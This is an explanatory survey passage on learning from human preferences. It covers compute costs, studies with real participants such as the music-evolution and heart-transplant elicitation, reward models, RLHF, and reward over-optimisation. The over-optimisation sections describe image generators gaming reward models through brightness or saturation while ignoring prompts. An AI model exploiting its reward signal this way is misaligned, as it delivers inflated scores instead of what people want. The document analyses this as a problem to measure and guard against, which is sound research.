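Treating computing time as unlimited is reasonable until the client has to wait for it. The standard update for a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of answers, so doubling the answers makes it take eight times as long. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) ran a method that uses a Gaussian process on a test function with only two dimensions. It completed about 850 comparisons in ten hours, or one every 42 seconds. With ten dimensions, it ran out of memory after 650 comparisons. They then replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network and estimated uncertainty only for its last layer, which has a small, fixed number of parameters. This version completed all 4,000 comparisons with ten dimensions.

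The memory failure probably had more to do with their software than with Gaussian processes. A matrix for the 1,300 candidates in 650 comparisons takes up about 14 megabytes, and the computer had 13 gigabytes of memory. Menn and colleagues ran a Gaussian-process method based on EUBO for 640 comparisons in 64 dimensions in about 82 minutes, or 8 seconds per comparison.

The acquisition rule can take longer to compute than the update. Another of Menn and colleagues' methods, GIPBO, chooses the neighbour that should reveal most about the slope of $f$. To score each possible neighbour, it refits the model twice, once for each answer the person might give. With 32 dimensions, this took over four hours for 320 comparisons, or about 49 seconds per question. A version that picks neighbours at random took 12 seconds for the entire run. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also chose random draws, because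 the usual alternative, choosing the behaviour with the most uncertain value, is computationally intractable in their setting. They also collect questions in batches, so that people can answer several at once and the program trains a new policy less often.

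## What happens when real people are asked

Real people get bored, misread the screen and try to work out what the program is doing. Studies with real participants are fewer and smaller than simulations, but they reveal problems that simulations leave out because simulated clients answer from a formula.

### Music bred from ratings

DarwinTunes was an online experiment in interactive evolution. MacCallum, Mauch and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of music by public choice*, started with two randomly generated loops of sound and let them reproduce and mutate for 100 generations without selection, to build up variety. Then 6,931 members of the public rated the loops over 2,513 generations. They used a five-point scale from "I can't stand it" to "I love it", according to Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music*. The program mixed the code of the top-rated loops to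 make each new generation. MacCallum explained in *On the origin of music by means of natural selection* (2012), a press release from Imperial College London, that the software could already make fairly good music for a single user. The experiment tested whether it could do the same with hundreds of listeners.

The loops became much more musical within a couple of dozen generations and were "really good" after 500 to 600, Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, told The World in *Musical Evolution Shaped by Consumers* (2013). Listeners' ratings supported this, as did software that measured how closely the chords and rhythms resembled those of Western music. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* takes the drift towards Western pop as a sign that listeners chose on aesthetic grounds and not at random.

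After those 500 to 600 generations, quality levelled off, so the last three quarters of the experiment added little. To find out why, MacCallum and colleagues used the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $z$ be a loop's appeal, $w$ the number of offspring it has, and $\Delta z$ the difference between its offspring's appeal and its own. The change in average appeal from one generation to the next is then

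$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar w}.$$

The covariance term measures how strongly listeners favour the better loops, and the other term measures how well offspring preserve their parents' appeal. Suppose the average loop scores 3.0, the chosen parents average 3.3 and their offspring average 3.1. Selection adds 0.3 and reproduction loses 0.2, so the average rises by 0.1. If reproduction later loses 0.3, progress stops, even though listeners are choosing as well as before.

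MacCallum and colleagues attributed the plateau mostly to this kind of loss in the fidelity of transmission. This seems plausible, because the chords and rhythms in a good loop fit together, and mixing two good loops can easily spoil both. If the researchers are right, more ratings would not have helped much, because the problem was how the program made new candidates. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* cites a commentary on the experiment, which notes that composers don't change music by random mutation.

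A crowd's ratings also don't describe any one person's $f$. A loop that everyone rates 4 beats a loop that half the listeners love (5) and half can't stand (1). Leroi compared the results to electronic dance music, and Scientific American notes that this style may partly reflect who chose to take part. MacCallum thought grouping listeners by genre could raise the quality but would take millions of users.

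### People who watch the program

Using a single participant avoids the averaging problem, but that person may pay more attention to how the program behaves. McCourt and Dewancker planned to test whether their Bayesian optimisation method coloured the fractal better than random search. Each person would complete several runs with each method, without knowing which was which, and then choose between the two winning colourings. McCourt and Dewancker report how the first testers reacted, but not which method won.

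The program always showed the current favourite on the right, next to a new challenger. Testers' first question was why the winner always stayed on the screen. Some felt tricked when they learned that some runs had used random search. One tester admitted to sometimes passing over the more attractive colouring for one that seemed likely to steer the program towards better images later.

Steering is a serious problem for the method, because the response model treats every choice as a report about $f$. If a tester picks a dull blue image in the hope of seeing brighter blues, the program raises its estimate of $f$ for the dull blue image and lowers its estimate for the image she preferred. Asking more questions doesn't fix this if she keeps steering.

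McCourt and Dewancker thought the worst problem was probably that testers didn't know what range of colourings was possible. The program began with 21 settings spread across the whole space, which would have given testers some idea of the range, but they had to judge those images before they had seen them all. The researchers considered letting people continue until they felt finished, and telling them less about how the experiment worked.

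The tester who steered the program expected her answers to make the images better. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, studied this expectation with 14 people, aged 19 to 32, who taught two robots. A robot arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot made happy, sad or angry gestures. Participants ranked three movements at a time, and the researchers compared three ways of choosing which movements to show:

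- **Information gain** is the rule for easy, informative questions that Bıyık and colleagues recommend.
- **CMA-ES**, an evolution strategy, draws movements from a normal distribution and shifts that distribution towards those the person ranks highest.
- **CMA-ES-IG** draws many movements from the same kind of distribution, sorts them into three clusters and shows the centre of each, so that the movements are easier to tell apart.

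Choosing questions by information gain favours movements that the program's current estimate scores equally, because the person's ranking of them is then most informative. As the estimate approaches the person's real preferences, she also finds these movements about equally good, and in this set-up they are usually mediocre. The robot therefore doesn't seem to improve, even though the program is learning.

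Participants ranked CMA-ES-IG highest, with an average of 1.48 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), compared with 0.89 for CMA-ES and 0.63 for information gain. They also rated CMA-ES-IG as adapting to them more than the other two methods did, giving it 5.18 out of 8, against 4.69 for CMA-ES and 4.48 for information gain. CMA-ES-IG was significantly easier to use than CMA-ES, but not significantly easier than information gain.

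In an artificial test with four or eight dimensions, information gain learned simulated users' preferences more accurately than CMA-ES-IG. The robot tasks had four and six dimensions, so the method that participants liked least may also have learned the most about them. We can't be sure, because Dennler and colleagues measured people's impressions, not the quality of the final movements. The sample was also small enough that they pooled the two robots' results. Still, the study suggests that easy questions alone don't keep people happy, and a person who sees no progress may well stop answering.

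### Forty questions about heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues ran one of the more complete studies with real people, from the questions to a policy based on the answers. Earlier exercises had asked people which patient should get an organ, or whether blood type should count for more than distance. Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions mix up means and ends. Someone may care about distance only because a heart that travels too far can fail. They therefore asked people to compare the results of a whole allocation system, described by six outcomes:

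- the average number of life years gained per donor heart, compared with the recipient staying on the waiting list
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive for a year after joining the list
- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from economically distressed communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are hard to match for biological reasons, such as having blood type O
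- the average distance that a donor heart travels, where less is better

In one example, option B gained 0.7 more life years per heart than option A and had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. It also meant 95 fewer transplants a year, and 55 fewer for patients from distressed communities. Participants could choose either option or "too close to call", and could explain their choice in writing.

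The program assumed that each person's utility was a weighted sum of the six outcomes. It first asked up to 30 questions with a cutting-plane method, which works quickly at first but can stall before it reaches high precision. If the weights were still too uncertain, a second phase took over:

1. The program lists millions of outcome profiles, spread closely over the part of the unit sphere where all outcomes are at least zero.
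2. It discards every profile that can't beat the current best one under any weights that still fit the answers.
3. It draws a small random sample of the remaining profiles, and the participant's comparisons put them in order.
4. It discards every profile that this order shows to be worse than the best in the sample, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until few profiles are left.

Among profiles on the sphere, a weighted sum is largest at the one proportional to the weights, so finding the person's favourite profile also reveals her weights. The target was an error of at most 0.05 in the weights, after scaling them to length 1.

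In simulations with six outcomes, random comparisons hadn't reached the targets after 250 questions, and the second phase alone needed more than 100 at high precision. The combined method needed about as few questions as Ge and colleagues' method, and its error was 30% lower when the answers were noisy. Zilberstein and colleagues chose it mainly because it was more robust to noise.

Twenty-six people finished the questions. They answered between 17 and 74 questions, 39.8 on average, and then ten more random comparisons to test the result. Another 22 people left early, after 8.3 questions on average.

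### How well the learned utilities predicted answers

The learned utilities matched 75.8% of the test answers. This count treats "too close to call" as a claim that the two options are exactly equal, which is too strict. Excluding those 12 answers raises the figure to 80.0%. With 26 people answering ten questions each, the 75.8% is uncertain by about six percentage points either way. Individual scores are not very informative, because chance alone would give them a standard deviation of about 13 points even if everyone were equally predictable, and the actual standard deviation was 16.

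Zilberstein and colleagues also report 91.2% at a tolerance of 0.1, which counts a clear choice as matched even if the learned utility of the other option is higher by up to 0.1. This test is too easy. By a rough calculation, a model that uses no information about the person and gives each outcome a weight of one sixth would predict a gap above 0.1 for only about one random pair in fifty, so it would match almost any answers. The exact figure is better evidence that the program learned something about each person, and comparing it with the score from the group's average weights would show how much.

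Real people's values might not fit a weighted sum. For example, someone might refuse any policy that neglects disadvantaged patients, whatever its other benefits. The researchers tested whether language models could do better for the 13 participants who had explained at least one choice. They gave the models each person's earlier answers and explanations and had them predict the test answers. In a second version, they also gave the models the linear utility. In a third, they used the models' predictions only for cases where the linear utility predicted a small gap.

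| Method | Correct test answers |
|---|---|
| Linear utility | 82.3% |
| Language model alone | 64.6–73.1% |
| Language model with the linear utility | 72.3–79.2% |
| Language model for close cases only | 74.6–77.7% |

The ranges cover three models, two of them small. None beat the linear utility, but the best came within four answers out of 130, so this result isn't strong evidence that a weighted sum describes people better. It does suggest the explanations added little that these models could use. The linear utility also did better for people who gave explanations than for the other 13, for whom it was right about 69% of the time. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that the people who gave explanations may have been more engaged and more consistent.

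### From answers to a policy

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained an allocation policy to score well under the average. They first calculated the best allocations for January to March 2019, knowing in advance which donors and patients would arrive. They then trained a neural network to imitate those decisions without that knowledge, and tested it in a simulation based on records from April to December. The table compares the trained policy with the US policy and with a greedy rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most life years.

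| Outcome | Average weight | US policy | Greedy rule | New policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
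| Transplant rate, hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best possible utility | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The new policy reaches 95% of the utility that perfect foresight would allow, compared with 66% for the current one. But the greedy rule reaches 92% without using anyone's weights, so about nine tenths of the improvement comes from pursuing life years, a goal many people would have named without answering 40 questions. The elicited weights account for the rest, mainly by giving the two disadvantaged groups a higher transplant rate than the greedy rule does. These figures measure success by the averaged utility itself, so they don't show whether the participants would choose the new policy over the current one if they saw both.

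The sample also limits the conclusions. Zilberstein and colleagues shared the survey in academic communities, and 14 of the 26 participants had doctorates and 15 lived in the north-eastern United States. The study shows that people like these can answer about 40 difficult comparisons and that a simple model can then predict most of their other answers, but not how patients, donors' families or the wider public would weigh the six outcomes. A larger sample from the same communities would make the averages more precise but not more representative.

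Even within this group, people disagreed. The weight on patients who are hard to match averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so most people must have given these patients little weight while a few gave them a lot. Averaging the weights maximises the participants' average utility, but Zilberstein and colleagues point out that other rules could emphasise fairness more.

### Fatigue and inconsistency

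Nearly half of the people who started the transplant survey (22 of 48) didn't finish it. Those who left answered 8.3 questions on average, with a standard deviation of 11.2, so most must have stopped after only a few questions and a minority much later. Fatigue is therefore probably not the main explanation. Early leavers may have disliked having to weigh twelve headline figures on one screen. Everyone who started, including those who left, answered about 25 questions on average.

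Zilberstein and colleagues excluded participants who dropped out from the results. If people who found the trade-offs hard were more likely to leave, the accuracy figures are too high for people in general. But the ten test questions always came last, when participants were most tired, which may have lowered the scores of those who stayed. Mixing in test questions from the start would separate these effects by showing whether accuracy declined over the session.

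The most direct way to measure inconsistency is to ask the same question twice. None of the studies here reports how often the two answers differ, but the transplant results give a rough upper bound. If the learned weights were perfect and all the mismatches among clear choices (20%) were random slips, two independent answers to the same question would differ $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$ of the time. The true rate is probably lower, since some mismatches must come from errors in the weights or from values that don't fit a weighted sum.

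Repeating ten questions would make a 40-question session a quarter longer. If the true rate of inconsistent answers were 20%, the rate measured for one person would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points, too large to judge how consistent she is. Pooling the results of 26 people would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points. A study of this size could measure how inconsistent people are on average, but not identify which of them are unreliable. It would not show whether a person who contradicts herself has a stable underlying preference.

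Some inconsistency in people's answers comes from the questions themselves. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained simulated robots from people's comparisons of short clips. Their program chose the clips on which several reward models disagreed most, a common rule in simulations. The two clips often looked identical to people because the robot's joints differed only slightly. The researchers added a "skip" button and increased the share of random questions. People still made mistakes, so the researchers also let the robot train longer between sessions, hoping the next clips would show more clearly what it had learned.

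### Simulated budgets and human ones

People may give about as many answers as simulations use, or hundreds of times fewer, depending mostly on how much the program assumes about $f$.

| Task | Answers from people | Simulated or theoretical number |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for six transplant outcomes | 40 on average | About 40 in simulation |
| Ranking 100 line drawings (Krol and McCormack) | 1,500 from one artist | At least 525 without errors or draws |
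| Robot-arm tasks (Hejna and Sadigh) | About 100 | Up to 50,000 in earlier simulations |

The agreement in the transplant study is less impressive than it looks, because the program stops once it has narrowed down the weights, however good or bad the answers are. Someone who clicked at random would probably also finish after a few dozen questions. The count shows that the procedure is short enough for people who are willing to finish it, but only the test questions show whether it worked. The theoretical bounds on the number of questions are much looser. The linear lower bound was about 14, and this method's guarantee, of order $d^2 \log^2(1/\varepsilon)\log(d\log(1/\varepsilon))$, comes to about 930, again ignoring constant factors.

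The robot-arm tasks need far more answers because the reward model is a neural network, which can represent many more functions than six weights can. A simulated person answers instantly by comparing two totals from the true reward formula. At five seconds per answer, a real person would need almost 70 hours to give 50,000 answers. Hejna and Sadigh consider it reasonable to ask someone for about a hundred.

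Watching the candidates also takes time. Dennler and colleagues asked each simulated user to rank 30 sets of four movements. With the real robot arm, participants ranked three nine-second movements at a time, so 30 rankings would take over 13 minutes of watching, not counting replays or time to think. In a pilot study, people also needed to look back at movements they had liked earlier, so the researchers added a box where participants could keep a favourite.

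Better questions probably can't close a gap of this size. In Hejna and Sadigh's simulations, choosing clips by disagreement helped in some tasks and made no difference in others. They instead trained the reward model on ten earlier tasks before asking about a new one, which cut the number of simulated answers needed by a factor of 20. With real people, their method learned to close a window, while the earlier method failed completely with the same amount of feedback. But the labels for the ten earlier tasks came from known reward formulas. For something like posters, which have no such formula, people would have to give those earlier answers too.

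## Training a model to stand in for the person

A robot that learns by trial and error may need a verdict on millions of its own movements, while Hejna and Sadigh thought it reasonable to ask a person for about a hundred answers. A reward model can cover most of this difference. The procedure has three steps:

1. A person answers questions about some of the candidates that the system currently produces.
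2. The program fits the reward model to all the answers so far.
3. The program trains the system to get high scores from the reward model, and then returns to step 1.

The reward model scores everything the person has no time to look at. Returning to step 1 takes the most effort, so it would be convenient to collect all the answers once and reuse them.

### Labels and feedback

Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, an essay by Paul Christiano, explains why this usually doesn't work. If people label a million photographs as cats or dogs, researchers can use those labels to train any number of classifiers, because the right label doesn't depend on the classifier. Feedback is a judgement of one particular system's output. In Christiano's example, a person scores each answer that a question-answering system gives. A different system would give different answers, which nobody has scored. The same problem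 comes up within a single training run, because the system's answers change as it learns.

People could instead write good answers themselves, which would be reusable like the photograph labels. Christiano objects that training on these answers gives every other answer a value of zero, even one that is just as good. It also forces the system to answer as a person would, when a stiff but clear reply or "I don't know" might be its best option. A system that holds whole conversations also changes the questions it receives. For example, users may explain its errors in great detail, which people rarely do with each other.

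Christiano therefore suggests training an evaluator to predict the person's ratings while using it to train the question-answering system. He leaves open whether the evaluator should score answers or compare them. Comparisons have an advantage because the task stays the same as the answers improve, whereas the standard for a score of seven would have to rise.

### The loss function

Most reward models learn from comparisons. Let $\hat f$ be the reward model, $x_n^+$ the candidate that the person preferred in comparison $n$, and $x_n^-$ the other one. Training minimises the loss

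$$L(\hat f) = -\sum_n \ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat f(x_n^+) - \hat f(x_n^-))}}.$$

The fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability of the answer the person actually gave, so the loss is large when the answers are improbable under $\hat f$. Suppose the reward model scores poster A one point above poster B, which gives a 73% probability that the client prefers A. Her answer adds 0.31 to the loss if she prefers A and 1.31 if she prefers B. Training then moves the two scores to make her answer more probable. The push is proportional to the predicted probability of the answer she didn't give (0.27 if she prefers A and 0.73 if she prefers B), so surprising answers change the model most.

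The reward model is usually a neural network, so adjusting it to fit one comparison also changes its scores for posters that nobody has compared. This is useful if the network already represents posters sensibly, which is why researchers rarely start with an untrained network. For text, they typically take a trained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number.

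### Robots and Atari games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to simulated robots and Atari games. The systems learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward at each step. The person watched two clips of one to two seconds each and said which was better, that they were equally good, or that she couldn't compare them. The program discarded the pairs she couldn't compare. It scored a clip by adding up the predicted rewards for each moment in it, so a judgement about a whole clip could teach the reward model about single moments.

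The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of any answer is then at least 5%, so a single answer adds at most 3.0 to the loss. Without this assumption, one mistaken answer on a pair whose scores differ by 10 would add 10, and training would distort many other scores to fit it.

On eight simulated robot tasks, systems trained on 700 answers from a person did nearly as well as systems trained on the true reward formula. The seven Atari games took 5,500 answers each, and the results were more mixed. In the driving game *Enduro*, the system did better with people's answers than with the game's own score, because people gave it credit for any progress towards passing another car. In *Q\*bert*, it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. These comparisons are rough, since each result with human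 answers comes from a single run, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the robot tasks.

People took three to five seconds per answer, so each task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. They judged less than 1% of what the systems did. A simulated robot learned to do backflips without a reward formula, from 900 answers given in under an hour. In that time it practised for about 70 simulated hours, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The OpenAI team needed two hours to write a reward formula for a backflip, and found the resulting flip less elegant than the one learned from people's answers.

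Christiano and colleagues also tested what happens if people give all their answers at the start of training. In *Pong*, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips presumably showed the system repeatedly missing the ball, so the reward model learned a lot about missing and little about winning. The researchers concluded that people need to keep answering throughout training.

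They asked about the clips on which several reward models disagreed most, the same rule Hejna and Sadigh used. In some tasks this did worse than choosing clips at random.

### Predicting taste in art

A reward model can replace a person only if her judgement is predictable from the information the model receives. People agree much less about art than about whether a robot has done a backflip. In a 2021 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Kiyohito Iigaya and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology tried to predict people's ratings of paintings. More than 1,500 people rated impressionist, cubist, abstract and colour-field works online, according to Neuroscience News' *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art*. Zhang and Kreiman's commentary on the study, *Beauty is in the eye of the machine*, explains that the researchers described each painting by 13 features, such as hue, contrast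 and whether it showed people. A program then estimated how much weight people gave to each feature.

The weighted sums predicted ratings of new paintings much better than chance. A program trained on paintings could also predict which photographs of food or swimming pools people would like. In a second version, the researchers used people's ratings to adjust only the last layers of a neural network that had already learned to recognise objects in about a million photographs. This worked about as well, although the researchers had not chosen which features the network should use.

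A model can predict people's taste much better than chance and still leave most of it unexplained. *Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks* (Vessel, Pasqualette and colleagues, 2023) reports that a weighted sum of image features predicts about 20% of the variance in ratings of art, and that a deep neural network reached 16.4%. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, a model that explains 20% of the variance would pick the painting a person prefers from a random pair about 65% of the time. By the earlier formula, such a prediction gives about 0.07 bits, roughly an eighth as much as an answer from someone who is right 90% of the time.

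A better neural network probably wouldn't help much. Vessel and colleagues cite studies in which the taste that people share accounts for only 10% to 20% of the reliable variance in ratings of art. A model that receives only the image has to give every viewer the same prediction, so it can't explain more than the shared part. Existing models are already at about that limit.

To find out what explains the rest, Vessel and colleagues had 33 people rate 148 artworks, first for appeal and then for how much each work related to their own lives and identities. Personal relevance strongly predicted appeal. But someone who likes a painting may then find reasons why it relates to her, so in another experiment the researchers created the personal connection themselves. They started with photographs that matched each participant's memories, interests or identity, and used a neural network to redraw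 them in the style of existing artworks. The 45 participants liked these pictures better than pictures made for somebody else, and about as much as real artworks. If the client likes a poster because the street in it looks like the one she grew up on, other people's ratings won't reveal this, however many there are, so the program has to ask her.

People agree more about faces and natural landscapes than about art, so a shared reward model should work better for faces and landscapes. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* found the same pattern with films. Its models of how beautiful a film looks from moment to moment worked for viewers whose ratings they hadn't been trained on, but less well for the artistic film *Loving Vincent* than for *Home*.

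Companies that build image generators now train reward models on far more answers than any of these studies used. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million votes that people cast between April 2025 and June 2026, comparing pairs of images from more than 100 generators. The model uses the Bradley–Terry loss and gives each image a single score for a given prompt, whoever the viewer is, so it can learn only the preferences that voters share. People probably agree more about generated images than about museum paintings, because generated images also differ in technical quality.

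Such a model can score an image on its own. This relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that seeing one image doesn't change how good another looks (*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, 2026).

*DyCoRM* (2026) tested four image reward models, a new one it introduces and three established ones, on picking the best of many candidates. For each of 100 prompts, eight generators made four images each, and every reward model picked one of the 32. Five expert annotators then ranked the picks and preferred the new model's. They ranked the picks only against each other, so the test didn't measure how far the winning picks fell short of the image a person would have chosen from all 32.

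### When the search finds the errors

*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that an image generator can raise its score from a reward model through brightness, contrast or saturation while ignoring the prompt. To guard against this, the team that trained on 5 million votes randomly changed these properties in the training images so that the reward model would rely on them less. They also added a separate penalty for tricks they had already seen.

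The general problem is over-optimisation, where raising the reward model's score further makes the result worse for the person. This happens because a search for the highest score tends to find candidates whose scores are too high.

For example, suppose the program draws posters at random, and their values to the client have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score is the true value plus an independent error, also with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Such a model puts 75% of random pairs in the right order. The program now hands over the highest-scoring of $n$ posters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case. With both means at zero and normal distributions, the expected true value of a poster with score $s$ is

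$$s \cdot \frac{\text{variance of value}}{\text{variance of value} + \text{variance of error}},$$

which here is $s/2$. Half of the winner's score is error, on average, so the client will be disappointed. But a higher score still means a better poster, so searching longer continues to help.

Now suppose one poster in 1,000 has colours so garish that the client would value it at $-3$. She has never answered a question about such a poster. She has always preferred the more colourful of two ordinary ones, so the reward model gives the garish poster a score of 8. The table shows the average result for the highest-scoring poster.

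| Posters searched | Score, no garish posters | True value, no garish posters | Score, one in 1,000 garish | True value, one in 1,000 garish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.7 | −1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 8.0 | −3.0 |

When some of the posters are garish, the client does best if the program stops after about 50. After 10,000, it almost certainly hands over a garish one, even though the score has gone up at every step. Testing the reward model on random pairs wouldn't give much warning, because only about one pair in 500 includes a garish poster.

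Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Using people as judges would have required too many answers, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge instead. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses, optimised responses to score well on the smaller models, and then scored those responses with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

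For the method of picking the best of $n$ responses, a simple formula fitted the gold score:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}.$$

The distance $d$ measures how far the selected responses differ from what the language model would normally write. It grows slowly, from 2.4 at $n = 1{,}000$ to 3.2 at $n = 60{,}000$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. This is good evidence that the formula doesn't just fit the data used to choose it.

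Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. Gao and colleagues also tested a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, a penalty for moving far from the original system. In their set-up it had the same effect as stopping early, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

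These results concern the gap between a reward model and the judge it learned from. They don't cover errors in a person's own judgement, because the experiment treated the gold model as right by definition.

### Fresh answers near the current best

In the poster example, it would take about 500 random comparisons on average to include one garish poster. If the program instead searches 10,000 posters and asks the client about the poster the reward model scores highest, it learns of the error from the first answer, because the search has already found where the model is most wrong. After the program refits the model, garish posters get low scores, and the next search finds either a good poster or a different error.

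Gao and colleagues estimate what repeated rounds of fresh answers should achieve in reinforcement learning, where the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$. If the person gives new answers $k$ times at equal distances along the way, and the constants stay the same in each round, the final score rises by

$$\beta d \ln k.$$

Two rounds add $0.69\,\beta d$, four add $1.39\,\beta d$ and eight add $2.08\,\beta d$, so the improvement grows by the same amount each time the number of rounds doubles. Fresh answers don't reduce the part of the loss that comes from random error, which is in $\alpha$. These figures are calculated, not measured, and Gao and colleagues expect the calculation to fail once the rounds become too short.

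### Updating after every 64 choices

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, made the rounds very short. At Google DeepMind, they trained a version of Gemma, Google's family of open language models, with 9 billion parameters. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The language model writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. For each prompt, the program picks two of the 16 responses and asks which is better. The reward model includes 100 small extra networks that start from different random settings, and each predicts the answer for all 120 possible pairs. The program asks about the pair for which the predictions vary most.
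3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit the 64 new choices.
4. It adjusts the language model to make responses with high predicted rewards more likely and those with low ones less likely.

Step 2 serves a similar purpose to information gain but is easier to compute. When the prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the rule favoured a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" over one between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing.

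Earlier algorithms of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. In step 4, the size of each adjustment depends on the predicted probability that a response beats its rival, minus one half, so responses that are likely to lose get a negative signal. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. With this change, the language model kept improving.

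In the offline method, people judge only responses from the original language model, and training happens afterwards. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the new algorithm did as well as the offline method did with 200,000. If each choice took a person one minute, this would save about 3,000 hours of work. Part of the gain comes from the frequent updates and part from the choice of questions.

The paper also projects a much larger gain, in which a million choices would do the work of a billion. Nobody has collected either number. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

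$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to each method's results, where $w$ is how often the trained model's response beats the original model's after $n$ choices, and then extended both curves. They had 200,000 training prompts with one choice each, so the projection goes five times beyond the data for the new algorithm and 5,000 times beyond it for the offline method. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If the offline method levelled off sooner, no number of choices would let it catch up, and if the new algorithm did, the gain could be much smaller than 1,000. The tenfold gain is a measured result, but the thousandfold gain is a guess about the shape of two curves.

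A simulator made all the choices in the experiment in place of people. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback scored two responses, and a random draw from the Bradley–Terry model decided which one won. Asghari and colleagues chose a much larger language model for the simulator so that its choices would be hard for the smaller one to predict, as a person's might be. But the simulator has one fixed utility and follows exactly the response model that the algorithm assumes. It also judged the final results. Real raters would disagree with each other and get tired, and we don't know how much of the tenfold gain would remain.

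### Written criticism of short stories

Comparing two stories takes several minutes of reading and yields at most one bit of information. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to get more from each reading by having the expert write a detailed critique and then give a score out of 100. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to write stories of about 1,000 words. The expert was also a language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. A second copy of Qwen3-8B served as the reward model, meant to imitate the expert's grading.

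For comparison, Ye and Benton first trained the writer directly on the expert's scores, which raised its average by 39 points. They then measured how much of this gain they could recover with fewer expert critiques. In the simplest version, the reward model received only the expert's grading instructions, and this recovered 8% of the gain before over-optimisation set in.

Ye and Benton improved the reward model in two ways. In the first, a stronger language model turned ten of the expert's critiques into a rubric, a detailed marking scheme that the reward model then followed. In the second, they trained the reward model itself on thousands of critiques and regularly added new ones about the writer's latest stories. The table gives the results. The numbers of critiques are approximate and calculated from the ratios they report, and the last column assumes that a human expert would need ten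 minutes per story.

| Method | Share of the gain | Expert critiques | Fewer than direct training | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics | Up to 35% | 3,000 | 50 times | 500 |
| Training on critiques, small budget | About 80% | 7,500 | Up to 20 times | 1,250 |
| Training on critiques, large budget | 100% | 50,000 | 3 times | 8,300 |
| Direct training on expert scores | 100% | 150,000 | | 25,000 |

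The largest savings came with the smallest gains, and recovering the full gain would still take a human expert about four years of full-time work. Results were better on a second task, in which a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, planned experiments in AI safety research. There, training on critiques recovered the full gain with a tenth as many critiques, but rubrics did no better than the plain grading instructions. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

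The reward model did as well when it learned only from the expert's written critiques as when it learned from both the critiques and the scores. With only the scores, over-optimisation began within 200 training steps in every round, even with the large budget.

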